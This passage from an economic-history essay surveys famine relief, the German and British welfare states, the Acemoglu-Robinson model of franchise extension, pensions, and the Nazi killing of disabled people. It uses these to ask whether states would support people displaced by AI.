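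Parliament had granted slave owners at least twice as much, £20 million, a sum that a supporter of the weavers once asked it to match. Just over half of the text of the 1833 act abolishing slavery in most British colonies dealt with money, according to History Ireland's *Ireland and the '£20 million swindle'*. The slave owners had allies in Parliament who could have obstructed abolition, while starving Irish labourers had no comparable bargaining power. But the grant came before the Bank Charter Act and in calmer markets, so it does not prove that the government could have borrowed as much in 1847.

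The Crimean War better shows what Britain could afford. Bates puts its cost at £69 million in 1854–56, when the Bank Charter Act was still in force. During the famine, some officials thought Britain could do more. Edward Twisleton, a senior administrator of the Irish Poor Law, told a parliamentary committee in 1849 that letting people starve was a "deep disgrace", and contrasted it with the money and lives Britain was spending on conquests in India.

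More money would not have saved everyone. The economic historian Peter Solar found that Ireland had a real shortage of food in 1845–47, and that stopping exports could not have made up for it. Stopping them might still have kept more food in Ireland during the worst winter, but officials would have had to distribute it in places with few shops or merchants. Disease also killed many people who were not starving.

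The winter of 1846–47 is therefore weak evidence of how a rich state would treat people who lost their livelihoods slowly, in places with working markets and money of their own. The later years are better evidence, because ministers had more time and cheaper food, and had seen the soup kitchens reach three million people. Yet they did not reopen the kitchens when the potato crop failed again in 1848, and people in Clare kept dying from the famine until 1850 or 1851.

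## How Germany and Britain came to build welfare states, 1883–1948

In 1883, Germany introduced the first national system of compulsory insurance for workers. In 1948, Parliament guaranteed a minimum income to almost everyone in Great Britain without a full-time job. In both countries, benefits that people could claim by right gradually replaced help that local officials could refuse. Some explanations of this change depend on the poor having been useful as workers or soldiers, and others do not, so the explanations imply different prospects for people displaced by AI.

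### Bismarck's insurance and the ban on socialists

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, used both repression and benefits against the socialist movement. In 1878 he persuaded the Reichstag, the national parliament, to ban socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers. The ban lasted until 1890, although socialists could still stand for election. While it was in force, the Reichstag passed three insurance laws.

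| Law | Main groups covered | Benefit | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness, 1883 | Industrial workers | Half pay for up to 13 weeks, and medical care | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third |
| Accidents, 1884 | Workers in mines and factories | Two-thirds of earnings for a worker who could no longer work | Employers |
| Old age and disability, 1889 | Most wage earners | A small pension at 70, or earlier for people unable to earn | Workers and employers equally, with a state subsidy |

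In 1885, about four million of Germany's 47 million people belonged to sickness funds. Most members had regular jobs in industry, where socialists found many of their supporters. Casual labourers and the very poor still depended on local poor relief. This suggests that Bismarck wanted to win over workers who might organise against the state more than he wanted to relieve poverty.

All German men over 25 could vote for the Reichstag unless they were on poor relief, but the Reichstag could not appoint ministers, so workers could not choose their government. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), add that landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside. They cite a historian who thinks Bismarck's main aim was to avoid revolution and reconcile workers to the state. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) similarly describes him as outbidding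 the party he had banned.

The insurance failed to defeat the socialists, whose share of the vote rose from about 6 percent in 1881 to nearly 20 percent in 1890. But it outlasted both the ban and Bismarck, who lost office in 1890. One likely reason is that workers had paid into the system and helped to run it. They chose most of the managers of the local sickness funds, and many of those managers were socialists.

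### Pensions and insurance in Britain before 1914

The British reforms began under a Liberal government that took office in 1905. The Old Age Pensions Act of 1908 gave up to 5 shillings a week to people over 70 with low incomes. Taxes covered the whole cost, so people who had never paid contributions could claim. At first the law excluded anyone who had recently received poor relief. In 1909 Parliament set up boards to fix minimum wages in four badly paid trades, much as the handloom weavers had asked it to do in the 1830s.

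The National Insurance Act of 1911 was closer to the German model. Its health insurance covered nearly all manual workers, as well as other employees who earned less than £160 a year. A male worker paid 4 pence a week, his employer 3 pence and the state 2 pence. If he fell ill, he received 10 shillings a week and free treatment from a doctor, but the scheme did not pay for his wife or children to see a doctor.

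Unemployment insurance covered far fewer people, about two and a quarter million workers in building, shipbuilding, engineering and a few other trades. It paid 7 shillings a week for at most 15 weeks a year. Ministers chose these trades because employment in them rose and fell with the business cycle, so a man who lost his job could usually expect another within months. The scheme made no provision for someone whose trade had disappeared.

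About 60 percent of men in Britain could vote in 1911, and no women could vote for Parliament. A man on poor relief lost his vote, but a man who drew a pension or insurance benefit kept it. This made the new benefits more secure than relief had been, because the people who depended on them could help vote out a government that cut them.

### Unemployment relief between the wars

When the First World War ended in November 1918, the British government gave unemployed former soldiers a temporary payment called the out-of-work donation. It gave a version of this to civilians who had lost war work. Recipients qualified without having paid contributions, and they received extra money for their children. In 1920 Parliament extended unemployment insurance to about 11 million workers but left out farm labourers and domestic servants.

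The wider scheme soon faced the kind of unemployment its designers had avoided in 1911. Coal, cotton and shipbuilding lost many foreign customers, and more than a million people were out of work for most of the 1920s. Many used up the weeks of benefit their contributions had earned. Parliament repeatedly extended their payments and let the insurance fund go into debt rather than leave them all to the Poor Law, though it had never done anything similar for the handloom weavers.

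Unlike the weavers, unemployed miners could vote. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to all men over 21 and most women over 30, and ended the rule that took it away from people on poor relief. But the unemployed were a minority, and in the financial crisis of 1931 a new coalition, the National Government, cut a man's weekly benefit from 17 shillings to 15s 3d. It also applied a household means test to people who had been out of work longest. If an unemployed man's working daughter lived at home, officials counted part of her wages against his payment. The coalition then won an election by a huge majority. Prices had fallen since 1929 by about as much as the benefit was cut, which may have made the cut easier for other voters to accept.

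In January 1935 a new national board introduced scales of relief that would have reduced payments in many districts. Huge crowds protested in South Wales and other depressed areas, members of Parliament complained, and the government suspended the reductions within weeks. The protesters could not strike, so this is some of the better evidence that displaced people can defend their support without being useful to employers. But they had working neighbours on their side, and the government had to face an election within two years.

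National funding also meant that a Welsh mining town no longer had to support its unemployed from its own shrinking tax base, as the weaving districts once had to.

### Beveridge and the end of the Poor Law

In December 1942 William Beveridge, an economist who had helped design the 1911 unemployment scheme, published a report on social insurance. He proposed that every worker pay the same weekly contribution and receive the same benefit when sick, unemployed or retired. Benefits were to be high enough to live on and paid without a means test. The public bought more than half a million copies of the report and its summary.

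Beveridge assumed that the government would also pay children's allowances, run a national health service and prevent mass unemployment. His scheme depended heavily on the last of these. Suppose unemployment benefit is 26 shillings a week and workers' contributions must pay for all of it. At the rate Beveridge used in his estimates, 8.5 percent of the insured unemployed, each person in work must contribute about 2s 5d a week. If half are unemployed, each must contribute the full 26 shillings. In practice employers and the state shared the cost, but the cost per person in work still rises just as fast with unemployment.

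Parliament put most of the plan into law between 1945 and 1948, when every adult over 21 could vote. Family allowances paid 5 shillings a week for each child after the first, and national insurance paid 26 shillings a week to a single adult and 42 shillings to a couple. The National Health Service treated everyone. The National Assistance Act of 1948 abolished the Poor Law and created a national, tax-funded payment for people who had no insurance or whose insurance had run out. The payment was means-tested, but claimants who were refused could appeal to a tribunal.

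Unemployment then stayed near 2 percent for about twenty years. Post-war Britain is therefore good evidence that a democracy will support a small number of unemployed people, but the new system did not have to support a large displaced population in those years.

### Why promises made under threat are not enough

Acemoglu and Robinson built a model to explain why a rich elite would give poor people the vote when it could simply pay them. Their answer is that the elite has a commitment problem, because its promise of future support is hard to believe if it can later break that promise without penalty. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed this work at length when it awarded them a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics.

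In the model, the elite holds power at first and the poor are the majority. The poor can revolt only in some years, and a revolution would give them the elite's wealth but destroy part of it. Each year the elite sees whether the poor can revolt that year, then either extends the vote, or keeps power and decides how much to tax itself. The poor then decide whether to revolt.

When there is no threat of revolt, the elite pays nothing because it has nothing to gain. When revolt threatens, it may offer generous transfers, but the poor know that these will stop once the danger passes. Extending the vote solves this problem by giving the decision to a poor majority, which will vote for transfers every year, whether or not it could still revolt.

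The frequency of the threat determines what the elite does. Let *w* be a poor family's yearly income without transfers, *t* the largest yearly transfer that taxes on the rich can fund, and *r* the yearly income the family could expect after a revolution. Let *q* be the chance of a threat in any future year, and *β* the value today of a pound next year. In a year of threat, the elite can prevent revolution by paying transfers, without extending the vote, if

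*w* + *t* × [1 − *β*(1 − *q*)] ≥ *r*.

The term in square brackets converts transfers that come only in years of threat into an equivalent payment every year.

Suppose a family earns £20 a year, the most it can receive in transfers is £10 a year, and a revolution would leave it with £27 a year. The threat of revolution arises in one year in ten, and a pound next year is worth 90 pence today. If a threat arises now and the elite keeps power, the family can expect £10 this year and an average of £1 a year afterwards. That is worth the same as £1.90 every year, for a total income of £21.90. This is less than £27, so the family revolts. If it gets the vote instead, it will have £30 every year and no reason to revolt. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it extends the vote.

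If the poor could revolt every year, the elite could keep power by paying them £7 a year. The poor would believe the elite's promise to keep paying, because stopping would never be safe. In this example, transfers alone are enough to prevent a revolt if the threat arises in more than about two years in three.

If the threat never arises, the family receives nothing beyond its £20 and never gets the vote. Making the elite ten times richer would not change this, because nobody in the model gives out of sympathy. But if the poor have the vote before the threat disappears, they keep their £30, though only because the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away.

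Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes harder once they have the vote and political parties have formed. Their own account of France shows that people can still lose the vote. France gave all men the vote in 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. Their later models allow for coups and, according to the Academy, for elections in which a small elite keeps control of economic policy, as in the American South after the Civil War.

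Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper's main proposition about when elites extend the vote, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes. One complication is that poor people may accept a temporary payment now if they expect to win the vote at the next threat. In the example, waiting would be worth about £25.70 a year to the family, less than the £27 from revolution, so the elite has to extend the vote at once. If revolution were worth only £25, the elite might be able to delay extending the vote.

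### How well the model fits Germany and Britain

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Germany introduced social insurance without giving workers more political power. Germany had the strongest labour movement in Europe, so workers could expect the threat, and therefore the benefits, to continue. This explanation may fit 1900 better than 1881, when Bismarck announced his programme and the socialists had just won about 6 percent of the vote. He seems to have acted in anticipation of the threat.

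Bismarck also combined concessions with repression. In *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that limited concessions can be dangerous because they may make a government look weak and encourage further demands. This problem does not arise when everyone knows the elite could defeat a revolt. Bismarck's Germany had a powerful army, which may be why it could offer insurance without inviting an uprising. But a government that can repress unrest easily and reliably has less reason to offer anything.

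The British timing fits the model less well. In the model, a poor majority votes for the largest possible transfer as soon as it can. Acemoglu and Robinson write that working-class voters became the majority in every urban constituency after 1867. Yet poor relief fell in the 1870s, and pensions arrived only in 1908. The delay was partly because about 40 percent of men and all women still could not vote for Parliament even after the reform of 1884. Taxes did rise from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, but the cost of the First World War accounts for part of the increase.

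### Testing the threat of revolution

It is hard to test whether fear of revolution led governments to extend the vote, because local riots and reforms may share a cause, such as a recession or a split in the ruling class. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) therefore looked at revolutions abroad, which could alarm a government without being caused by its own politics. They recorded revolutionary events across Europe from 1820 to 1938 and gave more weight to those in countries that were close in distance or language.

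They then examined the share of the potential electorate that could vote and the chance of a reform in a given year. They allowed for lasting differences between countries, shocks that affected all of Europe in the same year, and other possible causes such as income, education, trade and war. By both measures, nearby revolutions made suffrage reform more likely. They also found some evidence that war led to reform, but little evidence that countries extended the vote simply because they became richer and more urban.

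This is good evidence that fear mattered, although foreign revolutions may also have spread democratic ideas or encouraged local radicals. The results concern voting rather than welfare spending, and they do not show that elites extended the vote to make their promises believable, since a frightened government might just as well turn to repression or temporary payments.

*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tests the model's more surprising prediction, that groups who often threaten revolt will get less political power. In 1864 the Russian government created elected local councils and fixed the number of seats for peasants in each district. Peasants got fewer seats in districts where they had rebelled more often between 1851 and 1863, as the model predicts. But the model also implies that frequent unrest should have won peasants more benefits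 in districts without a council, where the threat of revolt was their main leverage. Dower and colleagues measured these benefits by the growth of rural schools and found the opposite.

Historians and economists have also questioned how deliberate these reforms were. Osborne (2024) argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Lord Grey that they use as evidence about the 1832 Reform Act. Treisman (2017) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concludes in *Democracy by mistake* that deliberate choices by elites may explain up to a third of them. In about two-thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes, such as calling an election or starting a war that they lost. If he is right, past elites gave up more power than they needed to, and people without leverage could not count on future elites to do the same.

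### Norway and the Bolshevik threat

The Russian Revolution of 1917 gave elites in other countries a new reason to fear revolution. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen studied how this fear affected social policy, mainly in Norway. Norway was neutral in the First World War, so military service is a less likely explanation for its reforms. Revolutionaries took over Norway's Labour Party in 1918, and it joined the Comintern, the Moscow-based international communist organisation, in 1919.

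Norwegian leaders took the danger of revolution seriously. Rasmussen and Knutsen report in *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies* that in 1920 the Conservative prime minister said people expected "the hardest of civil wars", and that he named successors in case of a coup. Parliament had rejected an eight-hour working day in 1909 and 1915 but passed it in 1919. The head of the employers' federation admitted that his members would have to abandon some of their old principles.

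When the fear faded around 1923, Norway kept the eight-hour day, but its Parliament dropped plans it had not yet enacted. Parliament passed an old-age pension law in 1923, which the Conservative social minister defended as "policy aimed at the preservation of society". But according to *Reforming to Survive*, Parliament never voted to put the law into effect. In 1936, a Labour government revived the plan with lower benefits.

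The Norwegian case supports the claim that promises made under threat are unreliable. It also suggests that a working programme can survive without a new extension of the vote, since repealing it means taking something away from people who already have it. But all Norwegian men had been able to vote since 1898 and all women since 1913, except people on poor relief, who were excluded until 1919. The eight-hour day may therefore have lasted because voters would have punished its repeal.

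Rasmussen and Knutsen also compared countries around the world. To measure the threat, they recorded whether Moscow had invited a party or union from each country to the Comintern's first meeting in 1919. The organisers invited only groups they considered truly radical, and local elites could easily notice an invitation. Countries with an invited group later cut working hours more than other countries did, and more of their industrial workers qualified for sickness and unemployment benefits. The findings on working hours held after accounting for economic growth, war and the strength of social democratic parties.

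Moscow did not choose these groups at random. Countries with radical unions probably also had large industrial workforces that could win shorter hours by striking. The Norwegian records are more convincing than the international comparison because in them politicians explain why they changed their minds.

People's power to threaten a revolution depends partly on whether their work is needed. Unemployed people can riot, but the Norwegian elite feared a movement of unions that could stop production and soldiers who might refuse orders. If machines did the work of both workers and soldiers, the same number of angry people would be less dangerous.

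### Mass warfare

The political scientist Herbert Obinger and the historian Klaus Petersen argue that the world wars greatly expanded European welfare states. Governments needed healthy recruits and loyal civilians, and afterwards they had to support veterans, widows and disabled men. In Britain, army doctors rejected many volunteers for the Boer War of 1899–1902 as unfit, and in 1906 Parliament allowed local councils to provide school meals. The out-of-work donation of 1918 went to former soldiers first, and Beveridge published his report midway through the Second World War.

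Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage make a related argument about taxes. They compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich much more heavily after mobilising mass armies, while extending the vote had little effect by itself. They attribute this to fairness, because people find it reasonable to make the rich pay more if the state conscripts poor men to fight. They doubt this argument will return, because modern armies need fewer soldiers.

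War cannot explain Bismarck's laws, which the Reichstag passed in peacetime, and it explains only part of the British reforms before 1914. It explains much better why benefits became more generous and nearly universal in the 1940s. This is discouraging for people displaced by AI, because the explanation applies only when the state needs ordinary people to fight or make weapons.

### Employers' need for healthy workers

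Some employers supported social insurance because it was useful to them. German industrialists helped shape the accident law, which replaced expensive lawsuits over injuries with predictable payments. Sickness insurance could get a skilled worker back to his job sooner, and benefits during a slump could keep him available until orders recovered. English farmers had used parish relief in much the same way.

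But self-interest rarely made employers generous on its own. Norway's employers had as much reason to want rested workers in 1915 as in 1919, yet they accepted the eight-hour day only when they feared revolution. Rasmussen and Knutsen cite other research that found business leaders more willing to accept redistribution when they saw a threat of revolution. Employers' interests probably had more effect on which benefits governments chose than on whether they provided any. Employers also lose this motive for supporting a worker once they no longer expect to hire that person again.

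### Party competition, votes and changing values

Politicians may also offer benefits to win elections, which requires only that the poor can vote. In 1906 the new Labour Party won 29 seats in Parliament, and the year before the Liberals introduced pensions, they lost one by-election to Labour and another to a socialist. Party competition may also explain why Parliament extended the vote. On this view, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 reform because they hoped the new voters would support them.

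Acemoglu and Robinson reject that explanation. The 1867 reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but by only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as unavoidable and tried to limit the damage. This is plausible for 1867, but it does not mean parties ignored the poor once they had the vote. The Liberals introduced pensions in 1908, when nobody in Britain feared an imminent revolution.

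Lindert compared countries between 1880 and 1930 and found that social spending was higher where more adults voted, which suggests that votes mattered. Acemoglu and Robinson also cite his figures for Sweden, which show no redistribution before 1920 and a sharp rise after the country became fully democratic. This slightly overstates the change, because Sweden passed a national pension law in 1913. Germany is a clearer exception, because it introduced social insurance decades before its parliament could choose the government.

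Changing values may have mattered too. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that new ideas persuaded elites to share power with poor men, because the same ideas had circulated in Europe for generations before Germany and Sweden became democracies. But they think changing attitudes explain why British women won the vote, since this did not threaten to redistribute much wealth from rich to poor. Elites may therefore be more willing to act on principle when it costs them little, which gives some hope for a society rich enough to support everyone cheaply.

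Votes and values can lead a state to provide for poor people who are not useful, but being useful often helped people get the vote. By 1918 millions of British men had served in the war, and many of them could not vote under the old rules. The law that gave the vote to all men over 21 also let those who had served vote at 19.

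## People who cannot work: the old and the disabled

Rich countries support millions of old and disabled people whom they do not expect to work again. Trammell and Ho treat this as a reason to think that transfers to people displaced by AI could continue indefinitely. This support is the best historical evidence for optimism, because the transfers are much larger than poor relief ever was and have lasted for generations. The strongest evidence against optimism comes from Nazi Germany, which kept paying old-age pensions while doctors killed disabled people in institutions, partly to save money.

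### Pensions and disability benefits today

Governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, spend an average of 8.1 percent of GDP on public pensions, according to the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*. English parishes never spent more than about 2.7 percent of GDP on all forms of poor relief. The OECD's *Old-age income poverty* counts people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, is less than half the national median.

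| Country | Public pensions, share of GDP | Poverty among over-65s | Poverty in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16.1% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| France | 13.4% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Germany | 10.8% | 12.6% | 11.8% |
| United States | 7.3% | 22.9% | 18.1% |
| United Kingdom | 7.1% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Norway | 6.5% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| Netherlands | 6.4% | 4.6% | 7.0% |
| South Korea | 3.8% | 39.7% | 14.9% |
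| OECD average | 8.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% |

The spending figures are for 2021 to 2023 and most of the poverty figures are for 2022. Norway and the Netherlands spend less than average on pensions but have very few poor old people, partly because their basic pensions are high. The United States spends more than either, but its pensions depend on past earnings, so people who earned little receive little. For someone who has never worked, a high minimum pension matters more than a large pension budget.

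A pension can also slowly fall behind incomes without anyone voting to cut it. In Estonia, poverty among old people rose by 30 percentage points between 2011 and 2022, to 37 percent. The OECD notes that Estonian pensions rise more slowly than wages, so pensioners fall further behind as they age. Faster growth would make this worse. If average income grew by 15 percent a year, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, a pension that started at 60 percent of average income and rose only with prices would fall to about 30 percent after five years, although it would still buy the same goods.

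Population ageing already provides evidence on whether voters will keep paying as the number of claimants rises. OECD countries have about 33 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, and the OECD's *Pensions at a Glance* projects 52 by 2050. If pensions kept their present value relative to output per person of working age, their cost would rise from about 8 to 13 percent of GDP. So far, governments have mostly paid. Ageing alone would have added 2.5 percent of GDP to pension spending between 2000 and 2017, but rising employment offset 1.1 points of that. A country whose workers had lost their jobs to machines could not rely on such an offset.

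Disability benefits are less secure. The OECD's *Unemployment, sickness and disability benefits* puts spending on sickness and disability at 5.9 percent of GDP in 2023. This looks too high, since it would mean these benefits cost nearly three-quarters as much as pensions. If the figure is instead a share of government spending, it equals about 2.7 percent of GDP. Norway spends nearly six times as large a share of its GDP on these benefits as Ireland does. Differences in health cannot explain this gap, which depends more on eligibility rules and the generosity of payments.

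Several governments have recently tightened those rules. A 2025 British law cuts one means-tested disability payment from the equivalent of €112 to €58 a week, but only for new claimants. New Zealand now refuses some unemployment and disability benefits to single people aged 18 and 19 whose parents can support them. Both changes spare most current recipients, who would notice a cut and could vote against it. They affect people who have not yet claimed, including young people who have never had a job.

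### The Townsend movement and Social Security

In 1935, the federal committee that planned Social Security estimated that at least half of the 7.5 million Americans over 65 depended on other people for support. Employers preferred younger workers, and many old people had lost their savings when banks failed. Their adult children were often out of work too. More than half the states had pension laws, but these reached few people and paid little.

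Francis Townsend, an unemployed doctor in California, published a plan in a local newspaper in 1933. The government would pay $200 a month to every citizen over 60 who gave up paid work and promised to spend the money within a month. The National Archives' *Social Security* describes the scheme, to be funded by a 2 percent tax on business transactions, as more a plan for economic recovery than a pension programme. Old people would leave their jobs to the young, and their spending would create more jobs.

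Supporters formed more than a thousand Townsend clubs within about a year, according to the Social Welfare History Project. By 1936 the organisation claimed over three and a half million members, and collected more than 20 million signatures on petitions. Historical Thinking Matters' *Townsend Pamphlet* puts membership at more than five million in 1935. Even the lower figure was nearly half the number of Americans over 65, though not all members were old. The older members had almost no labour to withhold, so their leverage came from votes and organisation.

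The plan was unaffordable. Economists estimated it would have taken half the nation's income, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement*. The Social Security Act of 1935 offered far less. A worker who earned an average of $100 a month for forty years would get a pension of $35 a month. Townsend's supporters were bitterly disappointed, and in 1936 Congress opened an investigation into their movement.

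History News Network's *Creating the "Senior Citizen" Political Identity* calls the Townsend movement arguably the main force behind old-age pensions. The Social Security Administration says only that there is some evidence that it prodded President Franklin Roosevelt to act. Roosevelt had told Congress in June 1934 that he would propose social insurance, when Townsend's headquarters was six months old. The movement therefore probably did more to get the law through Congress than to start work on it. A moderate pension must have looked attractive to members of Congress whose constituents were asking for $200 a month.

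The US Social Security Act of 1935 had two programmes for old people. One paid pensions to retired workers in commerce and industry who had paid a payroll tax. The other gave federal grants to states that helped old people in need, whether or not they had worked. The states decided who qualified and how much each person got. Congress removed from the bill a requirement that this aid be enough for a decent life, mainly because Southern members objected.

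The contributory pension left out farm labourers, domestic servants, the self-employed and several other groups, which together made up nearly half of all workers. About two-thirds of Black workers were in excluded jobs. Some historians blame Southern congressmen, who did not want federal money to make Black labourers less dependent on white landowners. Others put more weight on the Treasury's fear that it could not collect the tax from so many small employers. If the first explanation is right, these workers went without pensions because employers did need their labour and wanted to keep it cheap.

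In 1939 Congress extended the programme to wives, widows and young children, many of whom had never had paid work. In 1950 it added many farm and domestic workers and raised pensions sharply, which finally weakened the appeal of Townsend's plan.

### How pensions became hard to cut

Roosevelt believed that payroll contributions would protect Social Security because workers would feel they had a right to their pensions. The political scientist Andrea Campbell gives another reason in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). She found that older Americans were no more active in politics than younger ones in the 1950s, but became much more active as Social Security grew. The pensions gave them income, time after retirement, and a reason to pay attention to politics. Parties and interest groups then had a reason to court them.

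Richer people usually take more part in politics, but Campbell found that when the issue was Social Security, poorer pensioners, who depended on the programme most, were more likely than richer ones to vote, write to officials or give money. Pensioners also sent more letters to Congress when politicians threatened their benefits. In May 1981, soon after President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting pensions for people who retired early, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the idea.

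Congress cut future Social Security benefits in 1983 by raising the normal retirement age from 65 to 67. It phased the change in so slowly that nobody over 45 at the time lost anything from it, which protected people who were already drawing a pension or expected to soon.

Campbell's findings suggest that a programme can lead its recipients to defend it, even if they no longer work. This would help displaced people if the programme started while they could still vote. But it does not explain why Congress ended the federal guarantee of aid to poor mothers and their families in 1996. Congress had created that aid in the same 1935 Act, and the mothers could vote too. There were fewer of them than retired people, they voted less, and many other voters thought they had done nothing to earn the money.

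### Pensions in democracies and dictatorships

If pensioners' votes were the main reason for pensions, democracies should spend more on them than dictatorships do. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2002), in *Social Security and Democracy*, tested this with data from 90 countries between 1960 and 1990. Their basic method was to estimate

*P* = *a* + *b* × *D* + *c* × log *y* + *e* × *O*,

where *P* is public pension spending as a percentage of GDP, *D* is a democracy score from 0 to 1, *y* is income per person and *O* is the percentage of people over 65. The number *b* is the difference in spending between a full democracy and a full dictatorship.

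When Mulligan and colleagues left out income and age, *b* was 3.71, a very large gap in favour of democracies. But democracies were also richer and had older populations. With income, age and continent held constant, *b* was about −0.9, a small and uncertain difference in favour of dictatorships. They also rechecked Lindert's figures for 1880 to 1930, which link higher turnout to higher social spending. The link held among democracies, but the average non-democracy spent slightly more on pensions than the average democracy with similar income and population.

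Southern Europe provides a more direct comparison because Spain, Portugal and Greece changed from dictatorship to democracy in the mid-1970s. Between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, pension spending rose by 6.2 percent of GDP in Spain, 4.9 percent in Portugal and 6.5 percent in Greece, compared with 6.2 percent in Italy, which was democratic throughout. Spending in Spain and Portugal grew at similar rates before and after their dictatorships ended. Only Greece fits the theory that voting raises pension spending, because its spending stalled under military rule and rose quickly afterwards. In Chile, General Pinochet's government raised employers' payroll tax rates by almost 40 percentage points between 1973 and 1975, apparently to maintain social spending while the economy shrank.

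These results show that a state can pay large pensions without elections, but not that votes are unimportant. Mulligan and colleagues acknowledge that dictators may copy their democratic neighbours to discourage revolt, though they found little sign that countries followed their neighbours. Democracy may also raise pension spending indirectly if it makes a country richer. And total spending does not show who receives the money, since a dictator could pay generous pensions to retired factory workers and nothing to peasants.

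Marginal Revolution's *How and why does democracy matter?* (2003) describes a later paper by the same economists, which covered 142 countries. The paper again found similar social spending in democracies and autocracies, but autocracies spent more on their armed forces and were more likely to use the death penalty and restrict free speech. People who depend on the state therefore need to know how its rulers treat people they dislike, as well as how much it spends.

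### Which explanations cover people who have never worked

The belief that pensioners have earned their pensions is politically powerful but often inaccurate. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly Social Security payment in 1940, had paid $24.75 in contributions and collected more than $22,000 in benefits. The legal right to a pension is also weaker than most people think. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped the pension of a man deported for past membership of the Communist Party, although he had paid contributions for 19 years. The Court ruled that contributions do not give workers a property right to benefits, so Congress can change or withdraw them.

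People without a work record do much worse in the American system. Those who are old or disabled and very poor can claim Supplemental Security Income, a federal programme that does not require past contributions. In 2025 it paid a single person at most $967 a month, about half the average retired worker's pension. Claimants generally lose it if they have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that has not changed since 1989. This gap is what we would expect if retired workers are treated better because they are seen as having earned their pensions. If that explanation is right, a young person who enters adulthood after machines have taken the available work would have no such claim to support.

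Governments can count more than paid work towards a pension. Many pension systems now credit parents for years spent raising children, according to the OECD. The Netherlands goes further and bases its state pension on years of residence. It has one of the lowest rates of old-age poverty in the world, so a generous pension system does not have to depend on past work.

Family ties give workers a selfish reason to support pensions, since many would otherwise have to support their own parents. But the state can also use these ties as an excuse to do little. South Korea, where families traditionally looked after the old, did not start its main pension scheme until 1988 and still has the highest old-age poverty rate in the OECD. People with no working relatives gain little from workers' selfish reason to support pensions. If most families had lost their wages, few people would have money to share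 with relatives or taxes to save by keeping pensions low.

Nearly everyone expects to grow old, which helps explain why pensions are more popular than aid to poor mothers. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)*, counted 166 countries with some kind of public old-age pension. This self-interest would lead voters to support old people who had never worked, but not a healthy person of 30. Voters could support displaced people for the same reason while most still feared for their own jobs. Someone who already lived comfortably on capital would have much less reason to fear displacement.

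Pensions have also helped younger workers by taking older ones out of the labour market. Townsend made retirement an explicit condition, and many countries still reduce or refuse pensions to people who keep working. Mulligan and colleagues found such rules about equally common in democracies and dictatorships. This reason for pensions disappears once machines do the work, because retirement no longer frees a job for anyone.

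The right to vote best explains why people who have never worked are provided for, because adult citizens don't need a job to vote. Some dictatorships have also provided pensions, so votes are not always necessary. But voters can defend a programme once they depend on it, as they have with Social Security, and disabled people in Germany after 1933 had no such defence.

### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

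The Nazis passed a compulsory sterilisation law in July 1933. Doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it, according to Pearce's *Remembering the 'Unwanted' Victims*. The regime also used propaganda to teach the public to see disabled people as a cost. Mother Jones' *The Forgotten History of Disabled Children Under Nazism* quotes a school arithmetic problem about an asylum that cost 6 million marks to build. Pupils had to work out how many houses, at 15,000 marks each, the same money would have bought.

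Nazi Germany began killing disabled people in 1939. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* describes how the Interior Ministry ordered doctors and midwives to report severely disabled infants. Staff in special clinics then killed at least 10,000 children by the end of the war, using drug overdoses or starvation. In autumn 1939, Hitler signed a secret authorisation to protect those involved from prosecution, and extended the killing to adults. Historians call the adult programme T4, after the address of its Berlin office.

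T4 sent forms to hospitals and nursing homes, which reported on more than 200,000 patients. According to *The registration form procedure*, from the Berlin memorial to the victims, three doctors judged each case from a copy of the form. They wrote a red plus sign for death or a blue minus sign for survival, and the programme's medical head decided when they disagreed. By T4's own count, its staff killed 70,273 people in gas chambers at six sites between January 1940 and August 1941.

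The officials calculated what they had saved. A statistical report that American investigators found in 1945 at Hartheim, one of the six sites, assumed that each victim would have cost 3.50 marks a day and lived another ten years. With 360 days to the year, the total was

70,273 × 3.50 × 360 × 10 = 885,439,800 marks.

That was about 89 million marks a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of German national income. Germany could easily have afforded to keep these people alive. A society's wealth therefore doesn't guarantee that it will provide for people in need, even when they are few and cheap to support.

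Cost still influenced who died. *Exclusion of adults*, also from the Berlin memorial, reports that patients who could work productively and independently were the most likely to survive. Those who could do only simple tasks, such as gluing bags, were in much more danger. Whether an illness was hereditary made no practical difference, although the Nazis had justified the programme as a way to improve the race. *Groups of victims* adds that patients who disturbed the ward or needed a lot of care were also more likely to be selected. Most of the victims were long-term psychiatric patients.

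### The protest of 1941 and what followed

T4 sent relatives an urn of ashes and a death certificate with a false cause of death, but the killings soon became widely known. On 3 August 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned them in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, nobody would be safe in old age, and soldiers who came home disabled would be in danger too. The patients themselves had no leverage, but Galen was addressing families whose sons the government needed as soldiers.

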